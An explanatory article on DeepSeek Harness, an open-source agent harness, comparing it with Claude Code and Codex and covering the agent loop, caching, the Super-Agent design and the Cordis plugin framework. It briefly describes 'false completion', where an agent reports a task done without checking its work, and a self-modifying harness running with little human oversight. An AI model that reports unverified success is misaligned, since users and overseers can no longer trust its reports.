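# DeepSeek Harness as an open-source rival to Claude Code and Codex

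## What does an agent harness do between model responses?

DeepSeek Harness is a free, open-source program that lets an AI model do work on a computer, such as reading files, running commands and editing code. A language model can't do these things alone, and programmers call the software that lets it do them a harness. DeepSeek, a Chinese company based in Hangzhou, released the program on 13 August 2026. By 4 November the company counted 1.54 million daily active users, according to a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle, *DeepSeek’s AI Agent Platform Hits 1.54 Million Daily Users* (2026). Two American products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, do a similar job.

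A language model takes in text and produces text, though many models also accept images or sound. It reads and writes in tokens, units that are often a short word or part of one. Given a description of a broken program, it can write a plausible correction, but it can't open the file, apply the correction or check whether the program now works. It also remembers nothing between calls to its API, the paid connection through which programs reach it. Modular's *Agent harnesses* lists this among the gaps that surrounding software has to fill. The text the model receives with each call, known as the context, therefore has to contain everything it needs for that call.

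The harness is the software that assembles the context, carries out the actions specified in the model's response, and returns the results to the model. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, count four things as part of it: the standing instructions (the "system prompt"), the tools the model can call, the method for returning tool output to the model, and the method for shortening the conversation when it grows too long. A model that works through a task in many steps this way is called an agent.

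### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in detail for Codex, and Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* does the same for Claude Code. The two descriptions match on nearly every point relevant here. DeepSeek Harness appears to follow the same pattern, since its session log records instructions, reasoning, tool calls and their results.

1. The harness assembles the context. This includes the standing instructions, a description of every available tool, some facts about the computer (Codex gives the current folder, for instance) and the user's request.
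2. It sends all of this to the model and waits for a response.
3. It reads the response. If the response contains a tool request, it names a tool and the details, such as "shell" and the command to run.
4. It checks the request against the user's permission rules, and then allows it, refuses it or asks the user.
5. It runs the command and collects the output.
6. It appends the request and the output to the history and calls the model again with the longer text.
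7. If the history comes close to the most that the model can take in, the harness replaces the older part with a summary.
8. It stops when a response contains no tool request, or when the task hits a limit on steps or spending.

The harness checks permissions after the model requests an action but before carrying it out. This is possible because, as Modular puts it, "a request isn't an execution". The model's request to delete a folder is text, and nothing happens to the folder until the harness acts on that request. When the harness refuses, it sends the model a rejection message instead of the tool's output. Claude typically then tries another approach or reports that it couldn't proceed.

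Users can set how often the harness asks for approval. In Claude Code's manual mode, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the harness asks before every file edit and shell command. In plan mode, the model explores the project and proposes changes without editing the source files. In auto mode, a classifier model reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones. Interactive terminal sessions now start in auto mode, so by default users see far fewer approval requests than they would in manual mode.

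Sources define "turn" differently. Anthropic uses it for one pass through the loop, while Bolin uses it for everything between the user's message and the final reply, which may take hundreds of tool calls. Liu and Han use "step" for a single model call, which is the clearer term.

### Repairing a failing test

Programmers write tests, small programs that check whether the main program behaves as it should. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, a user asks Claude Code to fix the failing tests in auth.ts, a code file in the user's project.

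At the first step, the model's context contains the user's request and the tool descriptions, but none of the code. The model requests the shell tool, with the command that runs the project's tests. The harness runs the command and adds the output, which shows three failures, to the context. At the second step, the model requests the contents of auth.ts and the test file, and the harness appends both. At the third step, the model requests an edit to auth.ts and then another test run. The harness edits the file, runs the tests, and appends the output, which shows that all three failed tests now pass. At the fourth step, the model writes a message to the user that the bug is fixed. That response contains no tool request, so the loop ends.

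This example is simpler than most real cases. Only the second test run shows that the repair works, and it happened because the model requested it. The stopping rule doesn't check the work, so the loop would have ended the same way if the model had skipped that run and reported success after the edit. Modular calls this failure "false completion". A harness can guard against it with its own check. Claude Code, for example, lets developers attach code that validates the result when the agent finishes.

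A harness can also stop too late. Anthropic's software kit for developers, which runs the same loop as Claude Code, sets no limit on steps or spending unless the developer adds one, so a vague request such as "improve this codebase" can run for a long time. But a limit that is too low can stop the work before it is finished. A cap of two tool-using steps would have ended the example above just before the edit.

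### Why the input adds up

Because the model remembers nothing between calls, the harness sends the full history again at every step. Suppose that the fixed instructions and tool descriptions take up 7,000 tokens, and that each step adds 1,000 tokens of history. (The numbers are illustrative.)

| Step | Input at this step (tokens) | Total input so far (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,000 | 7,000 |
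| 2 | 8,000 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 16,000 | 115,000 |
| 20 | 26,000 | 330,000 |
| 40 | 46,000 | 1,060,000 |

If every step sends F tokens of fixed text and adds h tokens to the history, n steps take nF + h·n(n − 1)/2 input tokens in total. The second term grows with the square of the number of steps, which is why Bolin concedes that the loop is "quadratic" in the amount of data it sends. Going from 20 steps to 40 more than triples the input.

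Most of these 330,000 tokens are repeats. At step 20 the context holds 26,000 tokens, which is all the distinct text the model has received so far. The harness had already sent the other 304,000, or 92%, at earlier steps. Model providers therefore store the results of processing that text, reuse them, and bill the repeated text as cached input at a much lower price. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal rate, again an illustrative figure, the 20 steps would cost as much as 56,400 tokens at full price.

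The cached share of input can be even higher in real use. DeepSeek gave new desktop users a credit of 6 yuan, and *刚刚，DeepSeek Harness桌面端上线，梁文锋开送Token了* (智东西, 2026) reported an estimate of what it would buy, based on the mix of tokens in typical agent tasks: about 120 million tokens of cached input, 1.48 million of uncached input and 0.52 million of output. Nearly 99% of that input is cached, a share the toy example would need about 160 steps to reach. Typical tasks presumably either run long or start with much of their text already in the cache from earlier sessions.

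The provider can reuse cached work only for text that exactly matches an earlier request from the beginning onwards. If anything near the top changes, the model has to process everything after it again. Switching models or changing the list of tools mid-task has this effect. An early version of Codex lost the benefit of the cache because it listed some of its tools in an inconsistent order. Engineers therefore build harnesses to avoid changing earlier text. For example, when the user moves to a different folder mid-task, Codex leaves the earlier message about the folder alone and appends a new one.

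The history can't grow forever, because every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens for one call, including the response. Codex and Claude Code both use compaction, which replaces the history with something shorter once it nears a threshold. Claude Code writes a summary that keeps the user's requests and key pieces of code, but detailed instructions from early in the conversation may disappear, so Anthropic advises users to put lasting rules in a project file called CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code includes with every request. Codex uses a compaction service run by OpenAI, which returns a shorter list of items, including an encrypted one that preserves some of the model's understanding of the conversation. Compaction also costs a little money, because the new summary doesn't match the stored text and is billed at the full rate on the next call.

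Not every harness shortens the history. Mini-SWE-agent, which Liu and Han tested, always keeps the full history and gives the model a single tool for running commands. If the history outgrows the context window, the attempt ends.

### Tools, skills and other parts

A tool is an action the harness offers the model, with a description of how to request it. Claude Code includes tools for reading and editing files, searching, running commands and fetching web pages.

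A skill is a file with a written procedure for some type of task. The model at first sees only its name and description, and the harness loads the full text when the model chooses the skill. This saves context, but *Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent may finish a task without loading a relevant skill. The paper calculates that if a job needs four skills and the agent loads each independently with a probability of 0.6, it will load all four only about 13% of the time.

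A subagent is a second agent that the main agent starts for part of a task. It normally begins with an empty history. Only its final answer goes back to the main agent, so the files it read don't take up space in the main agent's context.

The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is a common standard for connecting tools and data sources, such as a company's database, to a harness. It defines only the connection, and the harness still runs the loop. Descriptions of connected tools can fill much of the context before any work begins, so by default Claude Code loads them only when the model needs them.

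A plugin is a separately written component that adds to a program or replaces part of it. In DeepSeek Harness, plugins supply nearly everything, including the agent loop.

A sandbox is an environment that limits which files and network connections an agent's commands can reach. This reduces the damage if a permission check lets a bad command through. A sandbox may not cover every tool. The Codex sandbox applies to Codex's built-in shell tool, but tools that the user connects through MCP have to enforce their own limits.

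### The three products

Claude Code is Anthropic's harness and uses the company's Claude models by default. Anthropic released a first preview in February 2025 as a program for the terminal, the window in which programmers type commands. Claude Code now also runs in code editors, a desktop app, a web browser and the workplace chat service Slack, with the same loop in each.

Codex is a family of OpenAI products that share one harness. OpenAI launched the terminal version, Codex CLI, in April 2025. The family also includes an extension for the code editor VS Code, a desktop app, and a cloud version that runs on OpenAI's computers rather than the user's.

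DeepSeek Harness, also called dsh, is the newest by more than a year. The August release was a preview for developers, who started it with a typed command and worked in a browser page. Version 0.2 followed on 29 September with installers for macOS and Windows, as 第一财经 reported in *DeepSeek Harness v0.2预览版正式发布* (2026). Users can now run it from the desktop app, the browser page or the command line, according to Amplifying's *DeepSeek Harness*. DeepSeek still calls it a preview.

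### "Agent = Model + Harness"

DeepSeek explains its product with the formula "Agent = Model + Harness", which it repeats in recruitment documents and official explanations, according to the Taiwanese technology site Kocpc. *Model + Harness = Agent*, a personal web page about a DeepSeek job advertisement, reports that the company counts everything except the model as part of the harness, from the agent loop and memory to the desktop software. *Agent Harness*, an online guide, credits the idea to Vivek Trivedy of LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents, who set it out in March 2026.

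In Modular's account, a harness gives the model information about its surroundings and a way to act on them, but doesn't make the model more capable, because it leaves the weights, the numbers that training produced, unchanged. DeepSeek's page for the August preview also gives the model the central role, calling it "the soul of an agent", while the harness lets the agent use tools and keep working.

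The model and harness are also harder to separate than the plus sign suggests. Users can connect many harnesses to another company's model, but both must use the same request format, and the model must be good at the style of tool use the harness is designed for. The page about the job advertisement describes DeepSeek's plan as "co-design", with the model and harness developed together.

The distinction is even less clear in everyday usage. Bolin writes of "our agent (or 'harness')", as though the two words meant the same thing. They don't in DeepSeek's formula, and the difference matters when someone reports that Claude Code beat Codex at some task. Unless the testers changed the default settings, they compared a Claude model in one harness with an OpenAI model in another, so they can't tell from the score alone whether the model or the harness made the difference.

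## What has DeepSeek released, and is it meant for the same work as Claude Code and Codex?

DeepSeek Harness started as a kit for people who build agents. Within seven weeks, DeepSeek had turned it into a desktop app that anyone can use to sort documents or write code. It now does the same work as Claude Code and Codex, as well as office work, for which Anthropic and OpenAI have separate products.

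### From job advertisements to a desktop app

In May 2026, DeepSeek engineer Deli Chen advertised two jobs in Beijing on X, for a product manager and a research and development engineer. According to DigitalToday, a Korean news site, the new team would build a tool called Code Harness to compete directly with Claude Code and Codex. DeepSeek asked product manager applicants for practical experience with both, and with Cursor and GitHub Copilot, which are also programming tools. But the advertisement also listed Manus and OpenClaw, which are agents for general tasks.

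So DeepSeek seems to have had more than programming in mind from the start. *Model + Harness = Agent*, the personal web page about the advertisement, also interprets the job description as a plan for a general desktop agent with coding as its first use. This is one outsider's view, but the later releases fit it.

DeepSeek released the first version, 0.1, on Thursday 13 August, the same day as the official version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, its updated flagship model. It offered this version to "agent harness developers", a much smaller group than programmers in general. According to Agentpedia, an online guide, the project's documentation warns that updates will break compatibility, so a plugin written for one version might not work with the next. DeepSeek was also still trying to attract users of rival harnesses. OODA Loop's *DeepSeek Harness launches as open source rival to Claude Code* mentions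 that V4-Pro came with support for OpenAI's request format and an integration with Codex.

DeepSeek released version 0.2, with the desktop app, on 29 September. It now calls the software a public preview and advertises it for "Everyday tasks, coding, or your own harness". The app works with Word, Excel and PDF files and web pages as well as code, and users can preview a result and refine it by chatting. In one of the company's examples, a user asks for a summary of the week's project notes every Friday at 17:00, and the agent sets up a recurring task. DeepSeek still labels the plugin for recurring tasks experimental.

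Users can also extend the app without writing code. In another demonstration, someone asks for a Pomodoro timer, which alternates periods of work and breaks. The agent loads a skill about writing plugins, writes more than 600 lines of code, installs the plugin and checks that it runs, in under five and a half minutes.

### Super-Agent and the limits of attention

On the evening of 31 October, the DeepSeek Harness team published a long technical article on the Chinese app WeChat, together with the code for a prototype. The article is about what happens when one person runs many agents. Each agent normally works in a session, a single conversation with its own history, and the team observed that a person can usually follow only three to five active sessions. In *折腾了整整1年，毫无保留地分享一下我这套Agent自动化系统*, 数字生命卡兹克 (2026) quotes the team's conclusion that the model's ability limits what an agent can do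 on a single task, but human attention limits how many tasks can run at once. The writer, who had spent almost a year automating work with agents, considers this the most important sentence in the article.

The team rejects the two obvious ways to run more tasks, which are handling them all in one session and giving each its own. A single session keeps all the information in one place, but the agent loop does one thing at a time and the details of different tasks get mixed up. Separate sessions get the work done faster, but none of them has all the information, and the user has to pass it between them.

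Super-Agent is the team's name for a design that separates coordination from the work. A permanent session, the Router, communicates with people and assigns tasks. Other sessions, called Workers, do one task each, with their own context and a full set of tools. They report to the Router, and only the Router replies to the user. The user should feel they are dealing with one agent that is always there. Someone could propose a plan in a group chat, change it later in a comment on GitHub (the site where many programmers store and discuss code), and expect the agent to follow the new plan.

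The article's example of a bug report shows how the parts work together. 字母榜's *详解Super Agent* (2026) and 李 (2026), in *DeepSeek又开源了！公布Super agent架构*, both describe the process:

1. Someone writes in the team's group chat that a program has a bug, without addressing the agent. The message is a "trigger", an event that can start work. Emails, calendar reminders, code review comments and automatic test results can be triggers too.
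2. Ordinary program code filters the messages by source, chat group and sender. It discards most of them without the cost of calling a model.
3. A model compares the remaining messages with policies that the team has written in plain language. One policy tells the agent to reproduce reported bugs silently and fix them if it can.
4. The Router creates a Worker for the bug.
5. The Worker tries to reproduce the bug in its own workspace. If it fails, or if the repair looks complicated, it stops there and nobody receives a message.
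6. If it finds a simple repair, it submits a pull request, a proposed change to the code that others can review before it takes effect.
7. Later comments on the pull request go straight to the same Worker. If a reviewer wants a different repair, the Worker can continue on GitHub with what it learned from the chat.

The Router does so little of the work that it may not need a tool for running commands. The team found that a small, fast model is often good enough for the Router, and recommends the strongest models for the Workers, because the quality of the code depends on them. The Router also doesn't need the full history of every task in its context, because the system gives each message, discussion and Worker an identifier, and shows the Router a short extract with the identifiers of related items. When a user mentions an old task, the Router can look up the message, then the discussion,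 and then the Worker that did the job.

This resembles a main agent with subagents, and Anthropic had recently argued in an article, according to 字母榜's summary, that a single agent is more efficient than a group of subagents. 字母榜 replies that the two arrangements are different. A main agent has to understand one large task, divide it up and coordinate the closely connected parts, whereas the Router only decides who gets which job. That is a good answer if the jobs are independent, but two Workers can still make conflicting changes to the same code. They may notice the conflict if they follow the same discussion, because they receive the same updates. Otherwise, they depend on the Router to spot it.

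### Early results

The team tested the design on artificial tasks in a simplified environment. Half of the tasks finished within 12.4 minutes and 95% within 15.7 minutes, which 李 describes as clearly better than a single session that could start subagents. Two smaller tests examined why the Router doesn't become a bottleneck:

- **Direct delivery.** When the team stopped sending follow-up messages straight to Workers, the Router had to make about 30% more decisions. The cached input rose from 23.2 million tokens to 31.8 million.
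- **Batching.** Messages that arrive while the Router is busy wait, and the Router then deals with them in one model call. This cut the model's time per decision from 6.4 seconds to 1.6.

These results support the claim that the design is fast, but they don't show whether it saves attention, which was the reason for building it. Super-Agent relieves people of supervising sessions, but they still have to review what the Workers produce. If many of the pull requests are poor, reviewing them could take as much attention as supervising the sessions did. 李 reports figures for time and tokens, but not for the quality of the repairs. The design also uses more tokens than a single session would, so any saving in attention comes with a larger token bill.

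### What the public can run

DeepSeek already uses a version of Super-Agent internally. 钛媒体's *DeepSeek发布全新Agent架构* reports that this version reproduces and fixes bugs, responds to code reviews and helps develop DeepSeek Harness. The public prototype, dsh-superagent, differs from the internal version. Constantin (2026) writes in *DeepSeek Super-Agent takes coding work from GitHub and team chats* that some ideas in the article "are not built yet" and that DeepSeek calls the prototype "not an official DeepSeek product".

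The prototype runs as an add-on to DeepSeek Harness. It works on a single GitHub repository (one project's code and its history) and can also take requests from Feishu, ByteDance's workplace chat app. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek team open-sources proactive coding agent research prototype* (2026), the software turns each authorized request into a work item, gives it a separate folder and session, and posts the result in the original conversation. A web panel lists whatever needs a person's attention. Like DeepSeek Harness, the code is free to use and change under the MIT licence.

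Other parts of the design are further from public use. The article describes emails and calendar reminders as triggers, but the prototype responds only to GitHub and Feishu. DeepSeek Harness can run tasks in the background, letting users add instructions or cancel while the agent works, but they have to turn this feature on. The article also proposes keeping the model's work, the task records and the user's files on separate machines, so that restarting one doesn't lose the task. A separate program, the Watchdog, would check whether the agent is still running and whether each task is making progress and heading in the right direction.

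The agent's best-known feature is off by default. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Drops Enhanced Coding Agent With Aim To Rival Anthropic* (2026) led with its ability to monitor group chats and suggest solutions "without being summoned". The prototype can do this, but according to Pogorelec's *DeepSeek open-sources Super-Agent, a coding agent that watches team chats for work* (2026), at first it only records which unaddressed messages it would have acted on. The team is supposed to review those records before switching to automatic mode. Until then, the agent works only on explicit requests, such as a mention by an approved user. People also merge the finished code themselves, unless the team names another account to do it.

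These are sensible defaults for software that reads everything a team writes. But with these settings, the prototype is more like existing tools than the headlines suggested. Claude Code, for example, already works in Slack.

### A rival, or a base for building rivals?

Bloomberg compared DeepSeek's Super-Agent with Claude Code. *Китайская DeepSeek представила конкурента ИИ-агентам OpenAI и Anthropic* (Белкин, 2026), a Russian report that draws on Bloomberg, added Codex to the comparison. Earlier, in August, TechNode compared DeepSeek Harness with Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work.

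*DeepSeek Harness 发布后，Agent 这门生意变了*, an essay published on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅) on 19 August 2026, warned readers never to measure DeepSeek Harness against Claude Code. In DeepSeek Harness, the chat window is a plugin, and the coding mode is just one ready-made combination of plugins. With a different combination, the same base could become an agent for law or accounting. The essay compares the coding mode to Lyra, a sample game that Epic Games gives to developers who use its Unreal Engine. Lyra is less fun than Epic's hit game Fortnite, but that doesn't make Unreal a bad engine.

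The essay names the intended customers as companies that build agents, corporate IT departments, systems integrators and plugin developers. Its hypothetical example is an insurer that wants to buy an agent for analyzing claims. The business staff like the agent, but the IT department rejects it because it would process customers' data in a sandbox on the supplier's cloud. With DeepSeek Harness, the supplier could replace that sandbox with one inside the insurer's own network and keep the rest of the agent. Comparing coding agents' performance wouldn't help this insurer choose, because its objection is to where the data is processed.

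王 (2026), in *DeepSeek Harness 真正赌的不是插件，而是AI 能不能修改自己*, came to a similar view four days earlier, concluding that DeepSeek was addressing developers who might build products for lawyers and teachers, and was not yet competing for those users itself. 王 had at first dismissed the software as overbuilt, because lawyers want to hand over a case file and teachers want to set and mark homework, and neither wants to configure plugins.

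This was largely right about the August release, and it matches DeepSeek's own description of the intended users. But the warning in the Huxiu essay is stronger than its argument. The essay accepts that it is reasonable to compare the coding mode with Claude Code, and objects only to judging the whole system by the result. Habr, a site for programmers, makes the same point more carefully, saying it is "correct, but incomplete" to call DeepSeek Harness an open-source coding agent.

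The intended users changed with the desktop app. Less than six weeks after the essay, DeepSeek was offering ordinary users a finished program with the slogan "Ready to use. Right now." Epic made Lyra mainly for developers to study, so the comparison no longer fits. DeepSeek's November count of 1.54 million daily users also suggests a wider public, since it is hard to believe that so many people build harnesses. 虎嗅 had said that DeepSeek might later launch its own agent products.

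The point about the base still holds, but it sets DeepSeek apart less than the essay implies. Anthropic also offers a base, a developer kit that companies can use to build other agents. DeepSeek Harness is best compared with that kit as a base and with Claude Code as a coding tool.

The American companies have also moved beyond programming, often with separate products. Besides Claude Cowork, Anthropic has a preview of Claude Duet, which reads a user's email and calendar, prepares a morning briefing and drafts replies. It needs approval before it sends a message, makes a payment, signs a document or deletes anything. OpenAI has adapted models for financial work and released ChatGPT for Excel, with connections to financial data providers such as FactSet and S&P Global. The closest matches between DeepSeek's and Anthropic's products are as follows.

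| Kind of work | DeepSeek | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | DeepSeek Harness | Claude Code |
| Documents and spreadsheets | DeepSeek Harness | Claude Cowork |
| Finding work without a request | Super-Agent prototype (for code) | Claude Duet preview (for email and calendar) |
| Building other agents | DeepSeek Harness | Software kit for developers |

In practice the division is less strict, because a coding agent that can run commands can do many other things. 数字生命卡兹克, who isn't a professional programmer, has built a system in which events rather than typed requests start most of the work. Claude Opus 5.5 does most of the programming, Codex reviews the code for up to three rounds, and other OpenAI models handle operations and control a web browser. The system asks for a decision before it deletes data, shuts down a service, spends money or sends messages to outsiders. This system,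 built with the American companies' models and tools, is close to what DeepSeek proposes with Super-Agent.

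## How is DeepSeek Harness built?

DeepSeek sums up the design of its harness as "everything is a plugin". Even the core parts, including the agent loop, are plugins, and developers can replace some of them while the program is running. Other programs that accept plugins usually have a fixed core that only the maker can change. A small framework called Cordis loads and unloads the plugins and tracks which ones depend on others. InfoQ's *The Open-Sourcing of DeepSeek Harness Opens the Door* (2026) calls this design a "micro-kernel", a term from operating systems that keep only the most basic functions in their core.

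### Why removing a component can force a restart

*A Programming Paradigm for Spatiotemporal Composability* (Shi, Zhang and Cui, 2026) sets out the theory behind Cordis. Cui also leads the DeepSeek Harness team. The paper starts from the problem that programs often have to restart when someone adds, removes or changes one of their parts. A restart discards everything that was only in memory, such as open connections, stored results and half-finished work, and rebuilding it takes seconds to minutes.

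The paper's main example is Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor. VS Code runs all its extensions in one shared process and can't unload the code of just one. If a user removes an extension whose code has already run, the whole process has to restart, which interrupts the other extensions. Colour themes and keyboard shortcuts don't require a restart because they contain no code. In June 2026, the team found that 87 of the 100 most installed extensions contained code, so removing any of them could force a restart.

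Only 7 of the 100 extensions declared a dependency on another extension that isn't built in. Shi and colleagues blame the design of VS Code, which lets extensions add to a fixed set of places, such as commands and views, but gives them no reliable way to use each other. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if most extensions didn't need each other. The 87 is better evidence that the restart problem is widespread, though it doesn't measure how often people remove extensions or how much they mind the interruption.

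Occasional restarts are tolerable in an editor, but they would be a bigger problem in the paper's other example, a future harness that keeps rewriting its own parts while agents are using it, with little or no human oversight. Restarting for every change would constantly interrupt the agents. A bad change could also disable the process needed to undo it. The paper proposes avoiding these problems by giving systems two properties, temporal and spatial composability.

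### Temporal composability: undoing what a plugin did

A system has temporal composability if removing a component reverses all the changes it made to the shared environment. Cordis does this by keeping an undo step for each one. For example, when a plugin adds a "spellcheck" tool to the tool list, the undo step removes it.

The right undo step for a change can depend on the state of the system before the change. Suppose a plugin raises the time limit for commands from 30 seconds to 60. To undo this, Cordis has to set the limit back to 30, or to 45 if it had started there. The plugin therefore has to supply the undo step when it makes the change.

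| Event | Time limit (seconds) | Undo steps in store, next one first |
|---|---|---|
| Plugin loads | 30 | None |
| Plugin makes first change | 60 | Set to 30 |
| Plugin makes second change | 120 | Set to 60, set to 30 |
| Cordis undoes second change | 60 | Set to 30 |
| Cordis undoes first change | 30 | None |

If Cordis applied the oldest undo step first, the limit would go from 120 to 30 and then up to 60, and the plugin would leave a changed setting behind.

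The formal version says the same thing for any kind of change. Let Γ be the set of possible states of the shared environment. (The paper calls this environment the "context", but it has nothing to do with the text that a model receives.) An effect is a function

e : Γ → Γ × (Γ → Γ)

It takes the current state γ and returns a new state δ and an inverse g such that g(δ) = γ. The inverse only has to work on the state this change produced, so "set to 30" qualifies.

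The system also keeps a function φ, which combines all the inverses so far. At the start, φ does nothing. After each change, the pair (γ, φ) becomes (δ, φ∘g), where φ∘g means "apply g, then φ". To remove the plugin, the system applies φ to the current state, which always restores the starting state γ₀. This works because applying φ gives γ₀ at the start, and each change preserves that result, since φ(g(δ)) = φ(γ). In the example, φ ends up as "set to 60, then set to 30", which turns 120 into 30.

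The proof assumes that every inverse works. When a plugin registers something through Cordis, such as a tool, Cordis can supply the inverse. For other resources, according to Habr, the plugin's author has to write the clean-up code. Some actions, such as sending an email, have no inverse.

The simple proof also covers only one plugin. Suppose plugin A changes the limit from 30 to 60, and then plugin B changes it from 60 to 120. If the user removes A first, A's undo step sets the limit to 30, although B is still there and set it to 120. Removing B then sets the limit to 60 instead of the original 30, although both plugins are gone. The paper's guarantee for a whole system therefore requires plugins to be independent, which means their effects can interleave without disturbing each other. Two plugins that add tools with different names meet this condition, but two that overwrite the same setting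 don't.

### Spatial composability: switching on and off with what is available

A system has spatial composability if its components can declare what they need from each other and the system starts and stops them accordingly. A service is something one plugin offers to others. Each plugin's code lists the services it requires, and Cordis checks the list whenever the available services change. A change can activate the plugin, deactivate it or have no effect on it.

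Take a plugin that writes sales reports and needs a database service.

| Event | Type of change | Report plugin |
|---|---|---|
| User installs the report plugin, with no database available | – | Stays inactive |
| A voice input plugin loads | Neutral | Stays inactive |
| A database plugin loads | Activating | Starts, and adds a "write report" tool |
| The database plugin unloads | Deactivating | Stops, and Cordis removes the tool |
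| A different database plugin loads | Activating | Starts again with the new database |

In a simplified form, let S be the set of services the plugin needs and A the set of services available. The plugin is active exactly when S is a subset of A. A change is activating if it makes this condition true, deactivating if it makes it false, and neutral if it does neither. The real system also has to reload the report plugin when a new database directly replaces the old one. The set of available services stays the same, but without a reload the plugin would keep using a connection that no longer exists.

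The example relies on both properties. When the database disappears, Cordis uses the stored undo steps to remove "write report" from the tool list. Otherwise the tool would stay on the list and the model might keep requesting it.

### Is everything a plugin?

DeepSeek Harness launched with modular code, divided into more than 230 packages, almost one for each capability. DeepSeek publishes a separate table of services and their roles, which shows the parts outsiders can replace. On 16 August, three days after the release, the table had 56 rows.

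| Role | Services | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seam | 26 | Intended point of extension | Connection to models |
| Core | 29 | Part of the common base | Session log, register of agents, register of tools |
| Bundle | 1 | Presumably supplied by a bundle, a set of plugins with its configuration | Agent loop |

According to Habr, a complete seam has three parts: a definition of the service, a plugin that provides it, and a plugin that uses it. For file access, the definition lists operations such as reading and writing. One provider might carry them out on the user's own computer, and another in a remote sandbox. The tool that the model requests uses the service, and it stays the same with either provider. The hypothetical insurer in the Huxiu essay needed this kind of swap.

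The slogan is nearly true as a description of how DeepSeek built the software. Even core parts such as the register of tools are plugins. The obvious exception is Cordis, which has to be running before any plugin can load. The slogan is less accurate as a promise to developers. On its launch page, DeepSeek tells them they can "select, swap, or extend any capability" in the configuration, and i-SCOOP, which covers digital business, quotes the documentation as saying that there is "no privileged core to patch". But the table marks only 27 of 56 services, counting the agent loop, as intended points of extension. A developer may be able to replace a core service too, but DeepSeek doesn't present this as normal.

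Keeping a core is sensible because plugins can only work together if they share something. A plugin that adds a tool, for example, has to know where to register it. If every developer replaced the tool registry with a different one, plugins would often be incompatible. Nearly everything in DeepSeek Harness is a plugin, and about half is meant to be replaced.

The numbers may have changed since August. Version 0.1.5, released in September, standardized the points where plugins attach, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek releases Harness 0.1.5 with V4.1 Flash support* (2026). In October, DeepSeek still listed "Agent loop" among the app's official plugins, along with the terminal and subagents.

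### Replacing the agent loop

The agent loop is the most interesting part to replace because it controls the order of everything else. A different loop could coordinate several agents, or start running tools before the model's full response arrives.

DeepSeek Harness reads its configuration in layers. It starts with the bundles that DeepSeek supplies and then applies the user's own changes, so users don't have to edit the original files. The configuration of the base bundle is 451 lines long, and the entry for the agent loop takes up four of them. *Deep Dive into DeepSeek's Latest Harness, DSH* (2026), a blog post that compares the code with that of Codex, describes how to replace the loop:

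1. The developer writes a plugin that provides the same service as the standard loop. It declares that it needs the standing instructions and the register of tools.
2. The developer changes the agent loop's entry in the configuration so that it refers to the new plugin.
3. Cordis unloads the old loop and undoes everything it registered.
4. Cordis starts the new loop once the services it needs are available, and reconnects the plugins that use it.
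5. If the new code fails to load, Cordis goes back to the last version that worked.

Changing one entry is easier than writing the new loop, which has to assemble the context, schedule the tools and recover from errors. By the blog post's estimate, this will take hundreds of lines of code. The new loop also has to offer the same interface as the old one, or the plugins that use that interface will stop working.

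The last step protects against code that doesn't load, but it can't detect a loop that loads properly and then works badly, for example by stopping before the task is finished. This matters for the self-modifying harness the paper describes, because a model will often make this kind of mistake. The blog post confidently claims that today's best models can write a complete agent loop, but it doesn't report a test. DeepSeek's demonstration, the Pomodoro timer, adds a feature to the interface and doesn't change the loop.

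### The session log

DeepSeek Harness keeps an append-only log of every session. The log contains the standing instructions, the model's reasoning, the tool calls and their results, the work given to subagents, and any other text that the harness adds to the context. Habr quotes the rule as "Model-visible means logged," which means that the log must be enough to reconstruct every request to the model. Developers who want to show the model a new type of information must add a new type of log entry for it.

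The harness also uses the log to do its work. It derives the model's history from the log, and several functions read the same entries:

- Resume continues a session after an interruption.
- Fork starts a new session from an earlier point in an old one.
- Replay goes through a past session again.
- Search finds something in past sessions.

In the earlier example of the failing tests, a user who disliked the repair to auth.ts could fork the session just before the edit and ask for a different approach. The test results would still be in the model's context. But the log records only the model's inputs and actions and doesn't back up the files, so the user would also have to restore the old version of auth.ts.

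A separate view called Trajectory shows the log as a timeline, which helps users find out why an agent went wrong. In DeepSeek's example, a user can click on a command to see its input, its result and its running time, 34 milliseconds. New entries are only added at the end of the log, so the earlier text stays the same and can be reused from the cache. TechNode reported that since version 0.1.5, DeepSeek Harness can also update the standing instructions without losing the cache.

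Hightower (2026), in *DeepSeek Harness Launches, DeepSeek Harness vs. Grok Build*, points out that Claude Code also keeps an append-only transcript of each session and resumes sessions from it. DeepSeek adds the strict rule about what the log must contain, as well as a built-in viewer; Claude Code users have to find the transcript file themselves.

The log also weakens the case for Cordis. The paper criticizes restarts for destroying information in memory, but DeepSeek Harness saves the most valuable information, the history of the task, in the log. *Deep Dive into DeepSeek's Latest Harness, DSH* concludes that a part only needs replacing without a restart if it keeps information in memory between turns that isn't in the log. Its best example is the part that decides which pieces of the history to keep and which to shorten. Changing the search service in Codex means editing two lines and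 restarting, which takes two or three seconds.

This objection is strong for someone who runs one agent at a time but weaker for someone who runs ten, because a restart stops all ten. It also stops any long tests or other commands they have started, and the log can't restore a half-finished command. The Super-Agent article shows that DeepSeek expects people to run many agents at once, but the article's design handles restarts by putting the task records and the model's work on separate machines. This is closer to the conventional solution that the Cordis paper criticizes as too coarse.

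### Four modes

DeepSeek Harness has four modes. Each loads a different set of plugins by default, according to DeepSeek's Chinese announcement, so the modes also demonstrate the design.

| Mode | What the model can use | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Tools for files, commands and web search, plus skills, planning and subagents | Ordinary work |
| Code | The same capabilities, through programs that the model writes | Tasks with many tool calls |
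| Minimal | A command line and a file editor | Testing models |
| Creator | Everything in Standard, plus tools for inspecting the running system and trying out plugins | Building plugins and new modes |

In code mode, which DeepSeek calls PTC mode in Chinese (for "programmatic tool calling"), the harness presents tools as TypeScript functions. The model writes a short program that calls several of them, instead of waiting for each result before requesting the next tool. i-SCOOP gives the example of a sequence that takes one round trip instead of the usual five.

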